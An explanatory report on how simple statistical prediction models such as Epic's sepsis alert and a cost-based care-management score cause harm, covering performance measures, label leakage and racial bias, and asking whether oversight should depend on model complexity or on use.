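# Serious harms from simple statistical models, and whether oversight should depend on model complexity

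## Simple statistical models and rules triggered by complexity

A statistical prediction model is a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into an estimate of something unknown, such as whether a patient will develop an infection or a borrower will default. Many of these models are simple, meaning that they are formulas, points scores or regressions with few enough terms for a person to write down and compute by hand or in a spreadsheet. Such models predate the computer. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess designed a score to predict which prisoners would violate parole. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recounts that the score gave a man points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Doctors, courts and lenders still rely on scores of the same form.

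Legislators and researchers have proposed duties for the makers and users of automated systems, including testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The condition that brings a system under such a rule is called its trigger. A complexity trigger applies the duties only to models above some level of complexity, or of a kind people regard as complex. Some legal definitions of artificial intelligence work roughly this way, as do laws that cover only models trained with very large amounts of computation. A use trigger applies the duties based on what an organisation does with a system and how that affects people, whatever the method.

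### From a patient's record to an alert

Suppose a hospital wants early warning of a serious infection. It records three yes-or-no facts about each patient: a fever above 38.5 °C, a pulse above 110, and an age of 75 or more. Staff then fit a logistic regression to past records, using a computer to find the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The weights are 2.1 for fever, 0.9 for pulse and 1.0 for age, with a constant of −5. A designer rounds the weights to 2, 1 and 1, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 4.

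An 80-year-old with a fever and a normal pulse has 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points. Adding the constant gives −2. This number is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that the infection occurs divided by the chance that it does not. The logistic formula converts it to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − points))

A patient with 3 points has a risk of 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. Each further point multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.7. The hospital sets its alert threshold at 10%, so a patient with 3 or 4 points sets off an alert and a patient with 2 does not. The threshold is based on how many false alarms the staff will tolerate, not on the regression.

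Doctors use a similar score, CHADS₂, to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A score of 0 corresponds to a risk of 1.9% and a score of 6 to 18.2%. Ustun and Rudin (2016) note in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that a panel of experts chose the variables and points for CHADS₂, so a points score need not come from a regression. They also warn that rounding weights to whole numbers can distort the predicted risks in ways that are hard to repair.

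### Measuring performance in 1,000 patients

The hospital scores 1,000 patients and later counts the infections.

| Points | Predicted risk | Patients | Patients who develop the infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 600 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 220 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 105 | 5 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 50 | 6 |
| 4 | 26.9% | 25 | 7 |
| All | | 1,000 | 26 |

The alert flags the 75 patients with 3 or 4 points, and 13 of them develop the infection. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 13 of 26, or 50%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 13 of 75, or 17%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the hospital lowers its threshold to 4%, the alert also flags everyone with 2 points. Sensitivity rises to 69%, but positive predictive value falls to 10%, and the staff have 180 alerts to answer.

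The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 26 × 974 = 25,324 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. The AUROC is 0.82, which is the share of these pairs in which the infected patient has more points, with each tie counted as half.

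An AUROC of 0.82 is respectable, but five in six alerts are false because the infection is rare. The alert flags half of the 26 infected patients and only about 6% of the 974 uninfected patients, but that is 13 true alerts and 62 false ones. In a ward where 260 of 1,000 patients develop the infection and the score separates the two groups equally well, the alert would flag 130 infected patients and about 47 others, for a positive predictive value of 73%. The AUROC would still be 0.82, because it is calculated by comparing pairs of patients, one from each group, and does not depend on the groups' sizes.

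Hospital data show the same pattern. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's second version had an AUROC of 0.92 at a health system in Cleveland. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the stays and emergency visits they analysed there. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only one in five flagged patients had sepsis.

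A model produces more false alarms when it recalculates its score all day. Epic's Deterioration Index estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is about to get much worse. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) checked its predictions in eight Midwestern hospitals, where deterioration followed within 12 hours in 0.7% of cases. At a threshold with 50% sensitivity, a clinician would have to look at 48 flagged predictions to find one true case. The AUROC was 0.76 when calculated per prediction and 0.69 when calculated per hospital stay.

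Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, is another separate property. The invented score is well calibrated in the first hospital, where it predicts a 12% risk for patients with 3 points and 6 of those 50 patients fall ill. In the ward with ten times as many infections, about 64% of patients with 3 points would fall ill, but the formula would still predict 12%. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two real British formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but anyone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked the second, which overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the first, which was well calibrated, selected 110.

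### Four meanings of complexity

People may call a model complex because of its method, its number of parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), how hard it is to understand, or the computation used to train it. The invented infection score is simple in all four senses. Its method is addition, its parameters are three weights and a constant, the whole model is short enough to write on a card, and any laptop could fit the regression in a moment.

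The Deterioration Index is harder to classify. It uses ordinal logistic regression, a variant of the same technique for ranked outcomes. It draws on 31 clinical measures, so a spreadsheet could hold it, and fitting it takes very little computation. But it is opaque to the nurse who sees the score. Epic treats the model as proprietary, and Byrd and colleagues found no public account of the demographics of its training data. Researchers also do not agree on what to call it. Byrd and colleagues describe it both as machine learning and as a regression. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) use "artificial intelligence" in the title of their paper, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, and "complex logistic regression" in its methods.

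Opacity of this sort is common, and commercial secrecy is only one cause. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) examined 109 articles that each developed a medical prediction model by regression. Only 37 presented the final model, so readers of the other 72 know that the method is simple but cannot compute anyone's risk. By contrast, publishing the weights of a large neural network lets anyone download every parameter, but reading billions of numbers does not reveal why the network produced a particular output.

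Training computation can part company with the other meanings too. Ustun and Rudin set out to find the best possible points score with small whole-number weights, and the search turned out to be a hard optimisation problem that standard solvers could not finish even on small datasets. They had to write a special algorithm. The product of all that work was a sum that a doctor can do without a calculator. (The computation was still trivial beside that behind a large language model.)

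Even within statistics, "simpler" has several meanings. Van Calster and colleagues use it for a model with fewer predictors, one without interaction terms, or one with a less flexible algorithm, such as logistic regression instead of a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A regression on 500 inputs is simpler than a tiny neural network if judged by the flexibility of its algorithm, but more complex if judged by its number of predictors. A legislator who writes a rule triggered by complexity therefore has to choose a meaning, and that choice determines which models the law covers. The Deterioration Index would probably be covered by a rule based on opacity, but not by rules based on these three meanings.

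### Autonomy, scale and feedback

Three further properties describe what surrounds a model. The first, deployment autonomy, is how far a system's output takes effect without a person exercising real judgement. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, a fully automated system in which the decision depends on the prediction alone, usually through a threshold. Where people make the decision, they can use information that the model lacks. Most real systems are somewhere in between, and a human signature at the end is little evidence that anyone exercised real judgement. An observer has to find out what happens if nobody intervenes, whether the reviewer has the time, information and authority to disagree, and how often reviewers do so.

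Two users of the same model can give it different amounts of autonomy. Gallo and colleagues explain that at Stanford Hospital, a Deterioration Index score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who were to meet and go through a checklist but did not have to take any particular action. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey connected the same index directly to their rapid response teams, and the share of high-risk stays with a team call-out rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Autonomy was low in both places because clinicians still decided on treatment, but the New Jersey arrangement left one fewer step to human discretion.

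Scale is the number of people and sites subject to the same model. It should include everyone the model scores, because people it wrongly passes over can also be harmed. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the Deterioration Index, and it produced more than five million predictions for 13,737 patients in five months at the eight hospitals that Byrd and colleagues studied. A badly chosen weight in a widely sold formula affects patients at every site that has not corrected it, whereas a doctor's poor judgement harms only that doctor's patients.

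A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs change the data later used to run, check or retrain it. Pagan and colleagues classify these loops by which part of the process a decision changes, and several of their examples come from lending. A lender sees repayment only from people who received a loan, so its refusals affect the data it uses to build the next model. If it charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk, the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps to make itself true. Granting a loan also changes the borrower's credit score, which is an input to the next decision.

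Decisions can also change who participates and what they are like. For example, a group with low admission rates may stop applying to a college, and a news recommender may shift its readers' opinions. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as reinforce it, so finding a loop is a reason to investigate but does not prove harm. The test for a loop in a real system is whether different model output would have changed the next batch of data.

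None of these three properties depends on the model's complexity. A four-line formula can make unreviewed decisions about millions of people and contaminate its own data, while a huge neural network may only advise one careful specialist. Which of these properties should determine whether a system is examined before and during its use?

### Six systems, and the many others

Six systems serve as evidence: Epic's sepsis alert, a score that predicted patients' costs to allocate extra care, a kidney formula that adjusted for race, a Dutch profile for finding student grant fraud, an Australian scheme that averaged annual incomes to calculate welfare debts, and predictive policing software. They qualify because outsiders documented, in varying detail, how each one worked and what went wrong, and because they differ widely in autonomy, scale and feedback.

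Cases picked for their failures can show how a simple model does damage and refute the claim that simple models are harmless, but they cannot establish how often simple models fail or whether complex ones fail more. That would require knowing how many models of each kind are in use and how the rest perform. Arshi and colleagues estimate that by 2024 researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing clinical prediction models, more than 150,000 of them based on regression. Most of these models were probably never used in patient care. Only 14 of the 109 regression articles in the study's sample reported external validation, which means testing a model on people and places other than those it was built on.

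The published record on models that reached patients is fairly encouraging. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use, 27% of them logistic regressions, and found that studies of their effects generally reported better care. But the reviewers judged 86% of the publications to be at high risk of bias, and hospitals have little reason to write up a model they switched off. This literature therefore very likely understates harm, whereas a collection of scandals overstates it.

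The Deterioration Index appears to be one of the successes, despite its false alarms. Gallo and colleagues compared Stanford patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be nearly alike. The combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert, although the margin of error ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points and deaths did not fall significantly. In New Jersey, Rutgers Health reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals introduced the index along with staff training and automatic calls to the response teams. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of that study, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm."

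## The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates every patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. The model was built into Epic's records system, which already held the data it needed.

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It has the same form as the invented infection score, but the fitting procedure penalizes large weights, so a weight stays large only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the nursing director says the model uses 50 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders, other illnesses and past hospital visits. That is few enough for a simple model, but Epic kept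 this formula proprietary too.

Epic built and tested version 1 on 405,000 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) from three health systems. Epic's own results were an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and a positive predictive value of 16%, according to *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), a talk to Ohio hospitals.

The model produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital sets its own alert threshold, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Two public emergency departments in Houston chose 6. A doctor or nurse there who opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or higher saw a pop-up warning (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The model was used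 at very large scale, but its deployment autonomy was low because the warning did not start any treatment.

### Diagnosis codes as the target, antibiotic orders as an input

To fit the regression, Epic needed to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis and often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has it. According to Tarabichi, Epic looked for a sepsis diagnosis in the record together with a sepsis-specific order or a completed chart entry, and set the model's target time six hours before that.

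Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, criticises both parts of this definition in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The diagnoses came from billing codes, and hospitals and departments bill differently. The time of onset was the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The target variable was therefore the sepsis clinicians recognised, timed to when they recognised it. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would have been labelled in the training data as not having it.

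The inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. These orders are excellent predictors of a later sepsis diagnosis in the same record, so a regression will give them weight. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that an input carries information about the answer that a user of the prediction either already knows or will not have in time.

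Suppose a doctor sees a confused, feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders raise the model's score above the alert threshold at 10:20. At 11:00 the patient's blood pressure falls and the record meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who compares the alert with the formal criteria will count it as a correct prediction made 40 minutes in advance, but the doctor learned nothing from it.

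### The Michigan evaluation of 2021

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Epic's definition had required only a billing code. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

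Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. At a threshold of 6 the model generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total, and it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 2,552 − 1,709 = 843, for a sensitivity of 33%. The positive predictive value follows from the same counts:

843 true alerts / 6,971 alerts = 12%

The other 6,128 alerts were false. Singh says in the University of Michigan article that even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The score did do better than chance, since a random sample of 6,971 hospitalizations would have included about 460 cases.

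Many of the 843 patients did not need the alert. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, which is one in 38 of all the alerts. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that the researchers counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterward.

Clinicians identified and quickly treated around two-thirds of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *A hospital algorithm designed to predict a deadly condition misses most cases*. The same report states that the model found only 7% of the cases that physicians missed, but this uses the wrong denominator. The model flagged 183 patients whom physicians missed, which is 7% of everyone with sepsis. Roughly 600 more patients had late treatment and no alert,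 so the model flagged closer to a quarter of the cases in which it could have helped.

Epic objected to the researchers' threshold, telling Healthcare IT News for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it was low and would suit a rapid response team screening broadly. The company recommended a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses. That would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases than the 1,709 missed at the lower threshold, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63.

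Epic's better defence is that it defined sepsis differently from the Michigan researchers, and Singh concedes that he does not think the company's analysis was wrong. Epic measured how well the score identified patients whom clinicians would later diagnose with sepsis and bill for, while the researchers measured how well it identified patients who would later meet clinical criteria. A hospital that wants an early warning needs a score that accurately identifies patients who will meet the clinical criteria, and Epic's figures did not show that its score did.

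### Predictions made before clinicians acted

Kamran and colleagues tested for leakage directly, using 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital. They calculated the accuracy of version 1 three times, discarding more of the late predictions each time. The strictest version kept only predictions from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. This could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

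| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Epic's spokesperson replied in the same article that several organisations had studied the same model in other workflows and published on its benefits to patients.

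Leakage does not explain the whole drop. The researchers also built a plain regression from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about what clinicians had ordered. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model, so a good part of the drop probably comes from having less data early in a stay. The scoring method may also contribute, because each patient's score was the highest one recorded before the cut-off, and a patient whose record stops after an hour has fewer chances of a high score than one who stays for four days. The rest of the drop fits leakage, and so do the differences between orders. The AUROC of Epic's model dropped to 0.53 when the researchers stopped at the first blood culture, which doctors order when they strongly suspect sepsis, but only to 0.61 when they stopped at fluids.

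The timing was no better in Houston, where the pop-up was live throughout 2023. Ostermayer and colleagues found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Across 145,885 visits, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% for sepsis in the next six hours. These figures rise to about 42% and 31% if an alert counts as correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any point during the visit or the hospital stay that followed, even before the alert.

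Accuracy also varied by hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients who had several illnesses at once.

The broadest summary is *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which pools 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. The studies differed widely in their designs and patients, so there is a lot of variation behind the average. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That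 is a fair point about its current products, but it doesn't change the finding about version 1.

Hospitals were unlikely to learn any of this from Epic's documentation. *Assessment of adherence to reporting guidelines by commonly used clinical prediction models* (Lu, Callahan and Patel, 2022) checked the documentation for 12 of the company's models against the items in 15 reporting guidelines. The documentation for the median model covered 39% of them, and much of the documentation had little information on external validation and fairness. A hospital could test the sepsis model on its own patients, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. Ward staff also find misses hard to notice, because nothing appears on the screen when the model misses a patient.

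### Version 2 and what changed besides complexity

Epic released a second version in 2022, a gradient-boosted tree model. This kind of model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that version 2 uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidates. Its method is more complex than version 1's, and calculating a patient's score by hand would be impractical.

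Wong and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of the two versions because they ran both on the same patients. Their study covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned version 2 on its own past records. They set the threshold at each site so the model detected 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUROC of version 2 | Positive predictive value | Score needed to catch 60% of cases |
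|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

In the same study, Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. Version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold. Its accuracy also fell much less when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Staff using Version 2 would still get three to seven false alerts for every true one.

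Those figures leave out some of the patients who fell ill fastest. Epic advises against relying on version 2 in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

Many hospitals have not switched to version 2. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Three months earlier, the company had put the numbers at 78 organisations for version 2 and 125 for version 1.

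Epic changed more than the method in version 2, so the added complexity may not explain the improvement. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, from company documents, that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. Epic had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. These changes address faults that critics had found in version 1, and Epic could have made all of them to a regression model. Wong and colleagues also judged both versions by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function, but Epic had trained only version 2 to predict it.

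Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston. Its AUROC, calculated per hospitalization, was 0.86, so local tuning is not essential for a good AUROC. But they did not run version 1 on the same patients, and version 2 also had a new target and new inputs. None of these studies isolated the effect of complexity, which would require fitting a regression and a boosted tree model to the same records, with the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis.

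### How the definition of sepsis changes the results

Dutta and colleagues show how much the measured accuracy of a sepsis model depends on how sepsis is defined. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 past encounters at the Massachusetts health system Mass General Brigham. They then ran it for almost six months without showing clinicians its scores, and compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis.

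The model's AUROC varied with the definition of sepsis, even though the patients were the same. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition based on Medicare's measure of hospital quality, the figures were 1.2% and 0.94, and under the CDC's surveillance definition they were 2.0% and 0.85.

The mix of patients matters at least as much. In this study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. A patient with sepsis is fairly easy to tell from one with a sprained ankle, and many such easy comparisons raise the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. For the same reason, the 0.63 from Michigan in 2021, which came from admitted patients, isn't directly comparable to the 0.92 from Cleveland, which included emergency visits.

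Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test for leakage. Stopping at the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3, which suggests that Epic's changes worked. Stopping at the first lactate test lowered the AUROC to 0.75, so the model may still rely partly on what clinicians already suspect.

### Alert burden, treatment and deaths

These studies measured the alert burden more thoroughly than anything else. At Michigan, version 1 flagged nearly one hospitalization in five. For version 2, Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues scored every prediction separately, which is closer to what a clinician experiences, and found 24 false alerts for each true one and an AUROC of 0.62.

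Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced later alerts that would have been useful. Wong and colleagues found that muting reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Clinicians who see many false alarms may stop responding to true ones, and some patients may get unnecessary antibiotics, but these studies counted alerts and did not trace how they affected care. A patient the model misses is worse off only if staff would have acted sooner with an alert, or if they took the absence of one as reassurance.

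No study described here shows that version 1 or version 2 caused a death. The 2021 evaluation counted missed cases and late antibiotics. Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess clinical outcomes, and Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure deaths. There is also little evidence that the alert saved lives.

The strongest evidence of benefit is a randomized trial of an alert built on Epic's model, run in MetroHealth's emergency department from August to December 2019 (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*). The alert appeared in the electronic record and went to a pharmacist for 285 patients, while for the other 313 the computer recorded it without showing it to anyone. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent more of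 the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days against 22.5. The two groups were about equally likely to receive antibiotics, so the faster treatment did not come from giving the drugs to more people.

This result is compatible with the poor validations. MetroHealth used the alert only in the emergency department, after running the model silently for nine months. In that silent test, the alert came before antibiotics in 54% of cases, which left room for faster treatment. The trial also tested the alert and the pharmacist together. Tarabichi's slides show that the median wait between a doctor's order and the first dose fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. The doctor has already decided to treat by then, so that part of the gain is probably due more to the pharmacist than to the accuracy of the score. Kamran and colleagues cite an evaluation of the alert elsewhere that found no improvement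 in the time to antibiotics.

In the trial, 17 of the 285 patients in the alert group (6.0%) died within 28 days, compared with 31 of the 313 others (9.9%). These numbers are small, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the alert had no effect. The margin of error runs roughly from 8 percentage points fewer deaths with the alert to slightly more. Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021) therefore overstates the finding in its title. The trial did establish that the alert led to faster treatment and a modest gain on a measure that combines survival with time out of hospital.

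A hospital without Epic's model would probably use a simpler rule, so the model's value depends partly on how much it improves on one. The usual rule, SIRS, flags anyone with two or more signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. Epic's nursing director told Healthcare IT News that in the company's first analysis the model identified about 10% more patients with sepsis than SIRS did. Before the trial, MetroHealth compared how well the two predicted death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with a suspected infection. SIRS flagged 91% of the patients who had that outcome and 87% of those who didn't. Epic's model, at a threshold of 5, flagged 89.5% and 32%. The SIRS figures came from a different study with different patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Neither comparison measured whether patients did better under one alert than under the other.

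*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, reports the most favourable figures on deaths. It compared about four months at the end of 2024, after one health system made Epic's model visible to clinicians, with the previous 14 months. In the later period, 1.21% of inpatients died, while a statistical model fitted to the earlier period had predicted 1.82%. The study was not randomized, so the season, the patients or other changes at the hospitals could account for some of the difference. The reduction is also suspiciously large, at a third of all inpatient deaths. Sepsis contributes to roughly a third of inpatient deaths nationally, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths.

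## A cost-based risk score and a race-adjusted kidney equation

Epic's first sepsis model predicted sepsis poorly. A model can also predict its target well and still lead to care going to the wrong people, as happened with two other American health scores. One predicts how much each patient will cost, and health systems have used it to choose patients for extra help. The other estimates how well a patient's kidneys work, and for years it gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result.

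### Selecting patients by predicted cost

Many American health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

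Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, outputs and target variable, which outsiders rarely see, and could link the scores to medical records. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

The score used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its program. For patients above the 55th percentile, it gave their primary care doctors some background data and asked whether the program would help.

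The researchers then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Based on earlier studies, the gap in blood sugar would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

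### Why an accurate prediction of cost was biased

The score was built to predict costs, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The score therefore slightly underestimated Black patients' costs relative to White patients', but the difference was only 3% to 4%, so anyone who checked calibration by race would have found little wrong.

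Spending depends on how much care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. After adjusting for the specific illnesses patients had, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits than their health would suggest, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

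Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly, and that care costs $12,000 a year. The other has no car and cannot easily leave work, so she misses appointments and her care costs $10,200. A model that predicts cost accurately will rank the first patient higher, and the second will have to become sicker to get the same score. If Black patients are more often in the second patient's situation, a more accurate cost model will reproduce the gap in spending more closely.

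The study does not establish why spending differed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients all contribute. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

The industry's own tests were unlikely to uncover the problem. *A Comparative Analysis of Claims-Based Tools for Health Risk Assessment* (Winkelman and Mehmud, 2007), written for the Society of Actuaries, compared how well a dozen such tools predicted later spending. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) made a similar comparison and broke the results down by medical condition, age and sex, cost, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race. A breakdown by race would probably have looked reassuring anyway, because this study also measured accuracy in dollars.

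### The simulated rise from 17.7% to 46.5%

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To measure the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and compared how many chronic conditions each had. If the Black patient had more, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients near the cut-off were equally ill, by which point Black patients made up 46.5% of the group.

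The 46.5% figure, the study's best-known result, shows how large the gap was, but a hospital that adopted a better score should not expect its program to have that composition. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which any real score would have to predict. It also replaced White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White patients from below the cut-off.

The researchers' next experiment gives a more realistic estimate. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested each on the remaining third. The models differed only in their target variable. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

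| Target variable | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but reduced the group's share of total spending by about a quarter. That reduction might concern a health system that runs the program mainly to save money, though avoidable cost is arguably a better target than total cost even for that purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programs save money by preventing emergencies, and often raise spending on primary care. Targeting avoidable cost also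 selected one and a half times as many Black patients as targeting total cost.

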